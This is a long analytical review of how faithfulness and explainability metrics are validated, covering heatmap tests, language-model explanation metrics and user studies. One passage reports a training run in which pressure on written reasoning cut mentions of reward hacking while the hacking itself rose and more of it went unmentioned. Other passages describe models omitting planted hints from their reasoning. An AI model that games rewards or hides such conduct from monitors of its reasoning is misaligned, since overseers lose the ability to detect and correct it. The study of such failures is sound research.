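A metric that works on a handcrafted network may fail on a large trained one. Oikarinen and colleagues warn that output neurons may differ systematically from hidden ones, which can respond to several unrelated things or to patterns with no name. Explanations of decision trees are also unusual because they consist of a few scattered pixels, while heatmaps of image networks usually mark connected regions. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti regard their synthetic benchmark as a complement to evaluation in real applications, not a replacement.

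A metric's failures on a test case generalize to other models better than its successes do. Recall ignores inactive inputs, so in any network it will accept descriptions that are too broad. When a failure follows from the metric's formula, as this one does, the size and realism of the test case don't matter. A failure that depends on details of the case, such as the colour of a background, is weaker evidence about other models. A success is weaker evidence still, because the constructed case may lack whatever would have made the metric fail.

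One response is to make the built cases more like ordinary models. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) did this for methods that look for circuits, the sets of internal parts that together carry out a computation. They trained transformers so that chosen parts performed the steps of a known algorithm and the other parts could not affect the output. The resulting networks keep the known circuit but are more realistic than networks compiled directly from an algorithm.

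A tester could use such a network to check whether a metric scores the true circuit above one with a missing or superfluous part. But the training that makes the true circuit certain also removes the backup parts that an ordinary network may contain, which take over when other parts fail. If a network has backups, a metric that removes one part at a time would undervalue both the original part and its backup. To check for this error, the tester would need another network with two copies of the same circuit.

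## Testing metrics for explanations written by language models

Language models can also explain their answers in words. If someone asks a model whether Rihanna is a researcher, it might reply, "No, because she is a singer." Researchers call this a post-hoc explanation because it follows the answer. Many models instead write out their reasoning before they answer, in a chain of thought that they can use to work out the answer.

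Explanations written by language models are harder to check than heatmaps. Occlusion calculates its attributions from the model's responses to altered inputs, whereas a language model writes an explanation as it writes any other text, by predicting likely words, and may simply produce the kind of reason people usually give. It might answer "no" only because most questions of that form in its training data had that answer, then give an explanation that is true and convincing but unfaithful. Checking the facts or the logic would not reveal the problem. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, consider a human study of faithfulness impossible for now, because nobody knows how seven billion parameters interact to produce one prediction.

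### What the main metrics test

Counterfactual Edits inserts a word into the question. If the answer changes and the explanation does not mention the new word, the test counts the explanation as unfaithful. This verdict can be wrong, because the new word may have changed the answer by shifting the model's focus to another part of the question. A faithful explanation would then mention that part instead.

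Simulatability measures how much an explanation helps a second model, the simulator, predict the first model's answer. The score is the simulator's accuracy with the explanation minus its accuracy without it.

Four metrics corrupt the written reasoning and check the answer again:

- Early Answering cuts the reasoning short.
- Filler Tokens replaces it with dots.
- Adding Mistakes inserts an error.
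- Paraphrasing rewords it without changing its meaning.

If the model relies on its reasoning, then cutting the reasoning short, replacing it with dots or inserting an error should change the answer, but paraphrasing it should not. The original tests mark each explanation as a pass or a fail. Continuous versions compare ẑ, the probability of the model's original answer, with ẑ′, the probability of that same answer after the edit. The score is |ẑ − ẑ′|, or 1 − |ẑ − ẑ′| for Paraphrasing.

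Parcalabescu and Frank's own metric, CC-SHAP, works without changing the text. It uses Shapley values to estimate how much each word of the question contributes to the answer and to the explanation, then converts these values to shares so that the two sets are comparable. The score is the cosine similarity between the two sets of shares. For example, if three words have shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for the answer and 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 for the explanation, the score is (0.06 + 0.09 + 0.06) / 0.46 ≈ 0.46. Identical shares would give a score of 1.

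A good score on any of these metrics does not show that the stated reasons are the model's actual reasons. If a chain of thought consists of irrelevant reasons followed by "so the answer is B", replacing it with dots may well change the answer, even though the reasons contributed nothing. CC-SHAP would not detect a model that relies on the right words but misstates how it uses them.

### Faithfulness or self-consistency

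Parcalabescu and Frank argue that all such tests, including their own, measure self-consistency rather than faithfulness. A faithful explanation has to describe the process that produced the answer, but the tests check only whether a model's outputs are consistent with each other. A model could produce its answer by one internal process and its explanation by another, and its outputs could still be consistent. Parcalabescu and Frank therefore regard self-consistency as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness.

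They also ran the tests on 11 models and five tasks, using 100 examples per task. The results depended heavily on the test. When Llama 2 7B judged whether one sentence follows from another, the share of its explanations that passed ranged from 1% to 65%.

Results from GPT-2, an older and weaker model, complicate the claim that self-consistency is necessary. On the same task it scored 0% on Early Answering, Filler Tokens and Adding Mistakes, and 100% on Paraphrasing. Its answers did not change when the text changed, which counts as a failure on the first three tests but a success on Paraphrasing. "Self-consistency" covers several properties, and a model can score perfectly on one of them while ignoring its reasoning altogether.

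Some researchers have responded by measuring what happens inside the model. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) uses activation patching, which replaces values inside a model and records the effect on its output. Another metric makes a model unlearn the knowledge behind one step of its reasoning, then checks whether the answer changes. These metrics use more relevant evidence, but they also need validating. Parcalabescu and Frank concede that even with access to the internals, it is unclear how much the process behind the explanation can differ from the process behind the answer before the explanation becomes unfaithful.

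Another reply is that a metric can indicate something other than the evidence it uses. A mercury thermometer, for example, measures temperature by the length of a column of mercury. Similarly, a test of outputs could indicate faithfulness if faithful explanations reliably scored higher on it. Checking this requires pairs of explanations in which one is known to be more faithful.

### Two models with the same answer and different reasons

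Chan and colleagues obtained such pairs for attributions by using random numbers as the unfaithful member. Random words would not work here, since any metric could reject gibberish for being gibberish. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, instead edit what a model knows. They make two versions of it, M₁ and M₂, that should give the same answer for different reasons. The explanation e₁ fits M₁, and e₂ fits M₂, so each is unfaithful to the other model. Causal diagnosticity is the share of pairs for which a metric F, applied to M₁, gives

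F(e₁; M₁) > F(e₂; M₁).

They built four tasks in this way.

| Task | Example and answer | How the two models differ |
|---|---|---|
| Fact Check | Is Rihanna a singer? No. | She is a researcher in one and a lawyer in the other |
| Analogy | Athens is to Greece like Paris is to …? France. | Paris is the capital of France in one and only a city there in the other |
| Object Counting | How many of "countertop", "grape" and "kiwifruit" are fruits? Two. | The grape counts as a fruit in one and the countertop in the other |
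| Multi-hop Reasoning | Are more people today related to Genghis Khan than to Julius Caesar? Yes. | Genghis Khan had seven children in one and eleven in the other |

In the main experiments, Zaman and Srivastava edited the models by stating the new facts at the start of the prompt. They supplied ready-made explanations so that each would mention the edited fact. They tested seven metrics, with CC-SHAP in two forms, on two small open models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. Each table cell gives the causal diagnosticity for Qwen, then for Gemma.

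| Metric | Fact Check | Analogy | Object Counting | Multi-hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual Edits | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.000 / 0.000 |
| Simulatability | 0.013 / 0.077 | 0.008 / 0.007 | 0.011 / 0.011 | 0.005 / 0.020 |
| CC-SHAP, post-hoc | 0.554 / 0.540 | 0.345 / 0.898 | 0.551 / 0.466 | 0.475 / 0.560 |
| CC-SHAP, chain of thought | 0.559 / 0.598 | 0.318 / 0.939 | 0.539 / 0.506 | 0.490 / 0.540 |
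| Early Answering | 0.752 / 0.416 | 0.501 / 0.300 | 0.468 / 0.286 | 0.490 / 0.465 |
| Filler Tokens | 0.824 / 0.280 | 0.554 / 0.551 | 0.432 / 0.266 | 0.515 / 0.470 |
| Adding Mistakes | 0.493 / 0.405 | 0.580 / 0.599 | 0.579 / 0.417 | 0.440 / 0.550 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.561 / 0.563 | 0.561 / 0.509 | 0.609 / 0.581 | 0.510 / 0.535 |

Zaman and Srivastava take 0.50 as the baseline and conclude that no metric beat it across all models and tasks. Paraphrasing did score above 0.50 in all eight cases, but the difference was significant in only five. No metric scored significantly above 0.50 on Multi-hop Reasoning. That task has only 200 questions, so a score has to reach about 0.57 to differ significantly from 0.50, which makes the result weak evidence against the metrics.

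These figures come from the first version of the paper. In the November 2025 version, Zaman and Srivastava describe Filler Tokens as the best metric overall and warn that continuous metrics can be sensitive to noise and to the choice of model. The Filler Tokens scores above illustrate this warning. On Fact Check, the metric's score for Qwen also fell sharply whenever the set-up changed.

| Set-up for Filler Tokens on Fact Check | Causal diagnosticity |
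|---|---|
| Qwen, new facts in the prompt, ready-made explanations | 0.824 |
| The same, but with the new facts written into the model's weights | 0.459 |
| The same as the first, but with the model's own explanations | 0.475 |
| An instruction-tuned version of Qwen | 0.299 |

### Ties and the baseline of 0.50

The scores near zero mostly reflect ties, which diagnosticity counts as failures. Counterfactual Edits was almost certain to produce ties on these pairs. In a post-hoc explanation the answer comes first, so inserting a word changes the answer for both explanations or for neither. The inserted word is random and the explanations are ready-made, so neither is likely to mention it, and both get the same result. Simulatability produces ties because both explanations support the same answer, so a simulator that follows either one makes the same prediction. The two metrics are unsuited to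 this test, and we can learn little from their scores about how well they detect other unfaithful explanations.

A baseline of 0.50 is also too high for any pass/fail metric. A metric that passes each explanation at random with probability q ranks a pair correctly only if it passes the faithful explanation and fails the unfaithful one. The probability of this is q(1 − q), which is at most 0.25 and falls to 0.0475 when q is 0.05.

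Zaman and Srivastava found that continuous versions of the four corruption metrics beat the pass/fail versions on every task. Filler Tokens, for instance, rose from 0.008 to 0.824 for Qwen on Fact Check. Much of this gain comes from breaking ties, since a continuous score consisting of pure noise would get 0.50. Counting a tie as half a success would make the comparison fairer:

P(correct order) + ½ P(tie).

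Any metric that treats the two explanations alike then gets 0.50, whether it is continuous or not.

Ties probably don't explain the low continuous scores. For Gemma on Fact Check, Filler Tokens scored 0.280, so it probably scored the *unfaithful* explanation higher in most pairs. The absolute value in |ẑ − ẑ′| may be responsible. Suppose Gemma gives "No" a probability of 0.70 when given only dots, 0.80 with the faithful explanation, and 0.55 with the unfaithful one, which contradicts the facts in the prompt. The metric then gives the faithful explanation 0.10 and the unfaithful one 0.15. The signed difference, ẑ − ẑ′, would give 0.10 and −0.15, which ranks the faithful explanation higher.

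### Whether the edits worked

Causal diagnosticity is meaningful only if the two models really have different reasons for their answers. Zaman and Srivastava checked this with perplexity, which is lower when a model assigns a text higher probability. They expected the faithful explanation to have the lower perplexity. On Fact Check it did in nearly all pairs, but on Analogy it did in fewer than half, probably because the edits conflicted with widely known facts. If the faithful and unfaithful labels are swapped in half the pairs, even a perfect metric scores 0.50.

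The Analogy pairs are also weak because the faithful explanation always says "city" and the unfaithful one always says "capital". "Paris is a city in France" is true in both models, so only the model with altered capitals has a clearly unfaithful explanation. A metric that simply gave one of these words a higher score could get a result close to 1 or close to 0, so CC-SHAP's 0.939 for Gemma and 0.318 for Qwen may have nothing to do with faithfulness. On Fact Check, a tester can rule this out by scoring each pair on both models. A metric that always gave the word "lawyer" a higher score would be right for one model and wrong for the other, and would average 0.50.

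Perplexity is itself only a proxy for whether the model used a fact to reach its answer. The prompt states that Rihanna is a researcher, and the faithful explanation repeats this, so the explanation's perplexity may be low only because the model has just read the same words.

The answers provide better evidence on Fact Check, where the edit should change "yes" to "no". In the other three tasks, the edit doesn't change the right answer. A model could ignore the prompt and answer from memory that Genghis Khan has more living relatives than Caesar. Both explanations would then be unfaithful, and neither order would be correct. A tester could check for this by changing the fact enough to reverse the answer, for example by stating that Genghis Khan had no children. If the model still answered "yes", the tester should drop the question.

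Zaman and Srivastava also repeated three tasks with MEMIT, a method that edits the model's weights. The metrics' scores under the two editing methods had correlations of 0.90 to 0.96. They conclude that the choice of method matters little, though they note that some rankings shifted. But Counterfactual Edits and Simulatability score near zero under both methods, which inflates the correlations. Without those two metrics, the published scores give correlations of −0.37 on Fact Check, 0.15 on Object Counting and 0.89 on Analogy. On two of the three tasks, a metric's score under one editing method is therefore a poor predictor of its score under the other.

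### Explanations that leave out an influence

Another common test, Biasing Features, plants a hint in the question, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. If the model switches to A without mentioning the hint in its reasoning, the reasoning counts as unfaithful. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, applied this test to three small models, and in every setting at least 80% of the chains of thought failed. They then scored the failed chains with other metrics. In one setting, 60% of them counted as faithful under Filler Tokens. For one model, at least half of those the unlearning metric could evaluate counted as faithful under it on every task.

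They argue that the test confuses unfaithful reasoning with incomplete reasoning, since a short text cannot report everything that influenced an answer. They sampled many chains of thought for each question and estimated the chance that at least one of k chains would mention the hint. With the professor's hint, the chance reached about 0.9 for Gemma at k = 16. It hardly rose with k when they conveyed the hint through hidden formatting or marks beside the answer.

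The rise with k is weaker evidence than they suggest. A model that mentions the hint at random 13% of the time would also have a 1 − 0.87¹⁶ = 0.89 chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 samples. The result is the same whether the other 87% of its chains of thought are incomplete or misleading, and someone who reads a single chain of thought still has only a 13% chance of learning about the hint.

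Their other experiment is more informative. They removed the hint from the question but kept the reasoning the model had written under its influence. Even when that reasoning did not mention the hint, it raised the probability of the hinted answer. The hint therefore acts partly through the text. But a misleading argument for that answer would also make it more likely, so this doesn't show that the stated reasons are accurate.

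The language model that decided whether a text mentioned the hint was also inaccurate, with a precision of 36% and a recall of 31% against the researchers' own labels. Zaman and Srivastava repeated the comparison using only texts that contained none of the hint's words, and their findings held.

Whether an omission matters depends on what the explanation is claimed to show. Biasing Features is a relevant test for an auditor looking for hidden influences, who needs explanations that report them. A user who wants to know whether the model relied on the steps it wrote down needs a different test.

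*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) computes new metrics from a model's probabilities, attention and gradients, and uses differences in what models mention as an outside check on them. All the metrics found a significant difference between two models, but one ranked the models in the wrong order. A test that required only a significant difference would have accepted that metric. Ranking two models correctly is not strong evidence for a metric either, because a random ranking would be correct half the time.

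### Training a model to score well

*Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether improving a model's score on one faithfulness metric also improves its scores on the others. The researchers sampled several chains of thought for each question and scored them with a single metric. They then trained the model either to imitate the highest-scoring chain or to prefer it to the lowest-scoring one, and evaluated the trained model with the remaining metrics.

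Among the four corruption metrics, training on one improved another in 45 of 72 cases on a set of science questions and in 51 of 72 on a set of logic questions. If the metrics were unrelated, about 36 of the 72 would improve. Training on Adding Mistakes made Paraphrasing worse in 8 of 12 cases, perhaps because Adding Mistakes rewards answers that change and Paraphrasing rewards answers that stay the same. For Llama 3.1 8B on the science questions, training on Adding Mistakes raised that metric's score from 0.097 to 0.191 but barely changed the Early Answering score, which went from 0.121 to 0.119. Training on the unlearning metric helped more consistently, improving the corruption metrics and CC-SHAP in 47 of 55 cases.

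Sun and colleagues do not claim to have shown that any metric is valid. When they read the new chains of thought, they found that most of the gains that several corruption metrics shared came from reasoning that agreed better with the answer. This is an improvement in self-consistency, as Parcalabescu and Frank would have predicted.

Other researchers already use these metrics as targets or as proof of progress. *Position* (2026) proposes training models on tests of self-consistency to make their reasoning more faithful. *CASE* (2026) presents a training method with the same aim and evaluates it partly with Filler Tokens and Early Answering. In Zaman and Srivastava's first results, Early Answering scored below 0.50 for Gemma on all four tasks, so a higher score on it is doubtful evidence of more faithful reasoning.

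A training run at Google shows how Goodhart's law can affect what a model writes about its own conduct. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes a passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) about a run that put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning. Google found that terms related to reward hacking, in which a model earns a high training score without doing the task as intended, became 61% less frequent over the run. Measuring reward hacking by counting these terms would have shown a large improvement.

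The model's solutions showed the opposite, with signs of reward hacking rising by 26%. The share of hacks that the model did not mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number unmentioned rose from about 11 to 46.

This was one small run, not part of any production model. But in a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the training process, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start, which is good evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the decline. Google could detect the change only because it had a measure of reward hacking that did not depend on the model's account.

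## Validating metrics and questionnaires against what people can do

Explanations are usually meant to help people with tasks such as catching a model's mistakes or predicting what it will do next. We can measure how well people do these tasks without knowing the correct explanation, so their performance offers an outside check on a metric. But it directly checks only usefulness, and a useful explanation can be unfaithful to the model.

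### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, divided evaluations into three levels:

- Application-grounded evaluation tests explanations on the real task, for example with doctors who are diagnosing patients.
- Human-grounded evaluation uses a simplified task, often with lay people. In forward simulation, for instance, participants see an input and an explanation and predict the model's output.
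- Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people and computes a score, such as comprehensiveness.

Experiments with doctors are slow and expensive, so most researchers compute a score without people and assume that explanations with high scores would also help people. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought such scores were most appropriate for types of explanation already validated with people, and they listed the links between levels of evaluation as open problems. They also suggested collecting results in a table with a row for each real task, a column for each explanation method, and human performance in the cells. Such a table could show which tasks a metric is good for, since a metric might rank the methods correctly for diagnosing pneumonia but wrongly for reviewing loans.

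### A simplified task and a real one

In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested the link between the two upper levels. They showed people 24 photographs of meals. A simulated AI judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of each meal's nutrients and was right 75% of the time. It explained each judgment with either four similar meals or a list of the main ingredients it had recognised.

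In the simplified task, 183 people predicted the AI's judgment. In the real task, 102 other people judged the fat content themselves, 65 of them with the AI's recommendations and explanations.

| | Similar meals | Ingredient list |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified task: trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Simplified task: correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
| Real task: trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.44 | 3.68 |
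| Real task: correct answers when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Real task: correct answers when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

People trusted the AI more in the simplified task when its explanations showed similar meals, but more in the real task when they listed ingredients. Their stated preferences reversed in the same way. Nothing in the results of the simplified task indicated that showing similar meals would help people catch the AI's errors. In the real task, people preferred the ingredient lists even though they were worse at catching errors with them.

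Buçinca and colleagues suspect that the simplified task forced people to study the explanations, while people doing the real task could skim them. They also had 11 people do the real task while thinking aloud, which demands more attention, and eight preferred the similar meals, as people had in the simplified task. Eleven people are too few to settle the matter, since if they had chosen at random, eight or more would have preferred the similar meals 11% of the time. But the reversal itself is solid, because they repeated both main experiments and got the same main results. The study tested only two types of explanation and one simulated AI, so it shows that a simplified task can mislead, but not how often.

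Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, looked more closely at ratings. They collected 2,166 predictions from undergraduates about the outputs of two classifiers, one for film reviews and one that predicted people's income from census records. The students predicted outputs, studied explanations from one of five methods, and then predicted the same outputs again. LIME improved predictions on the census records by 11 percentage points, and a method that points to a similar known case improved predictions about altered inputs by 9.5 points. Only these two of the 20 comparisons were significant, and about one false positive would be expected by chance.

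The students also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed them why the system "thought what it did". An explanation that combined several methods got the second-highest average rating on the census records (5.1) but improved the accuracy of predictions by only 0.3 points. Across all methods, Hase and Bansal found no evidence that higher ratings went with more correct predictions. For film reviews, the 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy as a rating rose from 4 to 5 was −2.9 to 5.2 points. A gain of five points per step would add up to about 30 over the whole scale, so a useful relationship is still possible, and Hase and Bansal do not say that ratings are unrelated to performance.

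### Automatic scores and human performance

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, tested the lower link with three scores, including the Pointing Game, that measure how well a heatmap overlaps a box a person drew around the object. They had 320 lay people judge whether an image classifier's label was right. For the heatmap method Grad-CAM on everyday photographs, the scores correlated with people's accuracy at 0.15 to 0.22. For the other combinations of method and dataset, the correlations were between −0.12 and 0.07.

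Two features of the design weaken this result. The correlations used only images that the classifier had labelled correctly, so the right answer was always "yes". They show whether a well-placed heatmap makes people accept a correct label, but not whether it helps them catch errors. Also, as few as two people may have judged an image with a given heatmap, so the accuracy for each image was unreliable. This would have lowered the correlations even for a perfect metric.

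In the same study, Nguyen and colleagues also tested heatmaps from a program that finds the most noticeable object in a picture and doesn't use the classifier at all. On everyday photographs, some of which the researchers had altered to fool the classifier, people were right 72.1% of the time with these heatmaps, 72.6% with Grad-CAM and 72.4% with no heatmap. Whatever Grad-CAM revealed about the classifier therefore made little difference to accuracy on this task. Showing people three similar training images instead raised accuracy to 76.1%.

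None of those three scores measures faithfulness, but Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, tested a metric that is supposed to. It was Deletion, a close relative of Pixel-Flipping. Their experiments involved 1,150 people. Participants studied images together with a classifier's predictions and heatmaps from one of six methods, then predicted its output on new images without heatmaps. Colin and colleagues defined a method's utility after K training images as

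Utility-K = accuracy after training with explanations / accuracy after training without them,

and combined the results for several values of K. A utility above 1 means that the explanations helped.

Utility depended heavily on the task. Grad-CAM had the highest utility, 1.34, for a classifier that told huskies from wolves partly by the snow or grass behind them. It scored 1.10 on a task with two families of leaves, where two other methods did best, at 1.13. No method helped with two species of fox that a classifier often confused. Deletion scores did not predict these results, and some of the methods with the best deletion scores were among the least useful in the first two tasks.

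With only six methods per task, a correlation has to exceed 0.81 to be significant, so these data rule out little more than a close relationship. The correlation may also be missing because deletion is a poor measure of faithfulness, as other tests of removal metrics suggest, or because more faithful heatmaps don't help people more. Colin and colleagues support the second explanation by pointing out that a heatmap shows where the classifier found its evidence but not what the evidence was. If it marks a fox's ears, the viewer still does not know whether their length, shape or colour mattered.

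### Explanations of known correctness

Researchers can separate these two accounts by setting an explanation's correctness directly, without using metrics. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* with 200 people and a simulated AI that sorted line graphs into two classes. One stretch of each graph determined its class, and a heatmap highlighted a stretch that overlapped the true one by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. Each participant saw only one level of correctness and had no prior knowledge of the subject. Participants made 20 predictions with feedback, then 20 more without it.

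People predicted less accurately when the heatmaps were 70% or 55% correct than when they were 100% correct, so correctness matters to users. But accuracy did not fall further between 70% and 55%, and the comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. With about 50 people at each level, the study could easily have missed a small difference. Even with fully correct heatmaps, only some participants did much better than chance. Lower correctness mainly reduced the number of people who worked out the rule, rather than lowering everyone's accuracy equally.

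This pattern could explain some of the earlier failures. Suppose three methods had a correctness of 55%, 62% and 70%. Based on these results, we would expect people to do about equally well with all three, so even a perfect faithfulness metric would not predict how well people do. A fair test of a metric needs explanations that vary widely in correctness but are otherwise similar. Six off-the-shelf methods may not vary enough in correctness, and their heatmaps also differ in sharpness and complexity.

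*Position*, a July 2026 paper on the foundations of the field, proposes making such tests routine. Before using a metric, researchers would name a task that people perform and show that the metric predicts their performance on it. For each task, researchers would also test whether properties they often assume to be good, such as sparsity, are good for that task.

### Why approval cannot validate faithfulness

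Asking people whether an explanation looks right is easier than measuring what they can do with it, but their ratings don't establish whether the explanation is faithful to the model. Suppose two classifiers both label a photograph "husky", one because of the animal's face and the other because of the grass. Someone who sees the photograph, the label and a heatmap that marks the face will give the same rating whichever classifier produced the label, although the heatmap is faithful only to the first. Faithfulness depends on how the model works, which the rater cannot see. Adding more raters, or more expert ones, does not help unless they know something about how the model behaves on other inputs.

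*AttributionLab* (2023) calls the resulting mistake confirmation bias, and *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (2021) lists the use of human annotations as ground truth as a trap. *Distributional Semantics Tracing* (2025) still defends a faithfulness metric partly by its agreement with a panel of language models standing in for human experts, and with a small informal human study.

Researchers can also design explanations to win approval. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026) interviewed ten people, who said they recognise fake product reviews by cues such as excessive detail and a promotional tone. The researchers then told a language model to explain its verdicts on reviews in terms of such cues, and to be convincing and trustworthy. When 166 people compared these explanations with highlighted words, they favoured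 the explanations on all six qualities they rated. They would probably have done so whether or not the cues had influenced the verdicts, because the cues came from what people already believed. Naveed and colleagues state that they did not assess faithfulness.

Low approval is equally weak evidence against a faithfulness metric. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) studied explanations that name a small input change that would alter the model's output, such as a different smell that wouldTurn a mushroom's label from "poisonous" to "edible". They had 167 people rate 85 of these explanations and compared the ratings with seven metrics, including the number of features changed. The correlations were mostly weak and varied between three datasets, and combining the metrics did not reliably help. However, the study could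 reliably detect only correlations of about 0.5 or more, and the ratings were only modestly reliable even after averaging, which lowers any measured correlation. At most, the result shows that these metrics do not predict which explanations people like, though they might still predict what people can do with an explanation.

Approval is the right standard when the criterion concerns people's impressions, as when Li and colleagues checked readability metrics against ratings.

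### Tasks that a persuasive explanation should fail

People's performance is better evidence than their approval because a misleading explanation can make them give wrong answers. But people can give right answers without learning anything about the model from the explanation. Hase and Bansal, Colin and colleagues, and *ALMANACS* (2023), a benchmark for explanations of language models, provide remedies for most of the ways this happens.

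| How people can succeed without the explanation's help | Remedy |
|---|---|
| The explanation gives away the output | Test people on cases for which they have no explanation |
| They guess the true answer, which is usually the model's answer too | Include as many model errors as correct outputs |
| They learn from the examples alone | Compare them with people who saw the same examples without explanations |
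| Having any explanation makes them pay more attention | Give another group explanations that ignore the model |
| The test cases closely resemble the training cases | Test on a different kind of input |
| They answer only the easy cases | Require an answer to every case |

A simple calculation shows how many model errors the test needs. Suppose a classifier labels any animal on snow "wolf" and any animal on grass "husky". A correct explanation marks the background, and a persuasive but wrong one marks the animal. Let c be the share of test images in which the animal and the background point to different answers. People who follow the correct explanation predict every output. People who follow the wrong one are right only when the two agree, so their accuracy is 1 − c. If people without explanations have an accuracy of b, the wrong explanation lowers the score only when

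1 − c < b, or c > 1 − b.

In the husky experiment, people who trained without heatmaps were right about 62% of the time, so more than 38% of the images had to conflict. Colin and colleagues met this condition by choosing images so that the classifier was wrong on half of them. On ordinary images, where such a classifier might be right 90% of the time, people who believed the wrong explanation would score 90% and appear to understand the classifier well.

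The same problem arises when people make decisions with an AI's help. In the meal experiment, participants who received recommendations without explanations were right 68% of the time, and those who also received explanations were right 74% of the time. But the AI itself was right 75% of the time, so participants would have scored 75% if an explanation had persuaded them to accept every recommendation. An explanation can therefore raise the overall score just by persuading people to accept more recommendations, including wrong ones. When Nguyen and colleagues altered photographs of dogs to fool the classifier, people who saw heatmaps or similar images tended to agree with its wrong labels. To avoid rewarding persuasion, a researcher can include as many wrong recommendations as right ones, or report the results for each separately, as Buçinca and colleagues did.

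Better performance on a well-designed task is evidence that an explanation conveys something true about the model, at least for the kinds of case tested. The evidence is indirect, because people can predict correctly for the wrong reason. Some of Baer and colleagues' participants predicted the AI's decisions accurately but gave the wrong answer when asked what pattern the AI had used. Asking people to state the rule as well as make the prediction would reveal such cases.

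Poor human performance can show that a metric fails to predict usefulness, but it cannot by itself show that the metric fails to measure faithfulness. For example, a complete list of a network's weights is perfectly faithful but would help nobody predict the network's output.

### Explanations without information

A "placebic" explanation sounds like a reason but carries no information. In the 1970s, Ellen Langer and colleagues found that people often accept such reasons when someone asks them for a small favour. Researchers can use placebic explanations to test a questionnaire, just as they can use random attributions to test a metric, because a good measure of explanation quality should score both low.

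In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) gave 189 people practice at deciding when to claim US Social Security. For each hypothetical person, participants chose the age they thought would bring in the most money over a lifetime, then saw the best age. One group received no explanation. Another received placebic explanations, for example that filing at 70 would pay this person the most. The third received real reasons, for example that someone with a long life ahead should wait for larger monthly payments. All three groups then worked on new problems without help.

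The average error in the test was 2.52 years with real explanations, 3.05 with placebic ones and 2.87 with none. The error with real explanations was significantly lower than with placebic ones (p = 0.0025) but not significantly lower than with none (p = 0.073), although according to the abstract real explanations beat both alternatives. The advantage over no explanation was significant for the bonus payments, which rewarded answers close to the best age (p = 0.036).

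Participants were nevertheless about equally satisfied with the AI agent whether its explanations were real or placebic. Shymanski and colleagues used an equivalence test, which can provide evidence that a difference is small, rather than merely failing to detect one. The result supported a difference of less than half a point on a seven-point scale, but only narrowly (p = 0.048).

The wording of the questions explains some of this. Of the three that measured satisfaction with the agent, two asked whether participants had enjoyed the agent or working with it, and only one mentioned explanations. Three other questions asked whether the explanations had helped, and their results were inconclusive, with neither a significant difference nor evidence of equivalence. Answers to these three questions had a correlation of −0.32 with test error, compared with −0.07 for satisfaction with the agent.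 But participants took the survey after the test, so those who had done well may have judged the explanations more kindly. The experiment gives good grounds for rejecting satisfaction with the agent as a measure of explanation quality, but not for rejecting every question one could ask users.

### Validating a questionnaire

Questionnaires need the same kinds of evidence as metrics, and they often lack it. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025) lists rating questions that researchers wrote themselves among the common tools of user studies. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) notes that the field has several definitions for the qualities it measures and no consensus on how to measure them.

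Validation usually begins with content validity, the question of whether the items cover the construct and nothing else. Researchers can ask a panel of judges whether each item is essential and compute the content validity ratio:

CVR = (nₑ − N/2) / (N/2),

where N is the number of judges and nₑ is the number who call the item essential. If nine out of 12 do, the ratio is 0.5. It is zero when half of them do and negative when fewer do.

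Robert Hoffman and colleagues applied this ratio to nine questions for a scale of satisfaction with explanations, published in 2018. Shymanski and colleagues started from a similar list but narrowed it to the feeling of satisfaction. Evidence for the original questions does not necessarily apply to a changed set, and a panel might well have objected that enjoying an agent differs from being satisfied with its explanations. Even a perfect ratio shows only that judges think a question belongs to the construct, not that people given better explanations will answer it differently.

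The next steps use participants' answers. The fake-review study is a good example because Naveed and colleagues published the full results, including the unfavourable ones. Participants compared the two types of explanation on six constructs, each with its own set of questions. Naveed and colleagues then ran a confirmatory factor analysis, which tests whether the answers fit a structure that the researchers specify in advance. It treats each answer as

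answer = λF + error,

where F is the person's position on the construct and λ, the loading, is the strength of the link. With standardised answers, λ² is the share of an answer's variance that comes from the construct. The mean of λ² over a construct's questions is the average variance extracted (AVE), which should be at least 0.5.

The Fornell–Larcker criterion for discriminant validity requires the square root of a construct's average variance extracted (AVE) to exceed the construct's correlation with every other construct. Roughly, a construct should be more closely linked to its own questions than to other constructs.

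| Construct | Cronbach's alpha | √AVE | Correlation with satisfaction | Correlation with cognitive load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | 0.86 | 0.87 | – | 0.35 |
| Understandability | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.33 |
| Trust | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.33 |
| Decision support | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.32 |
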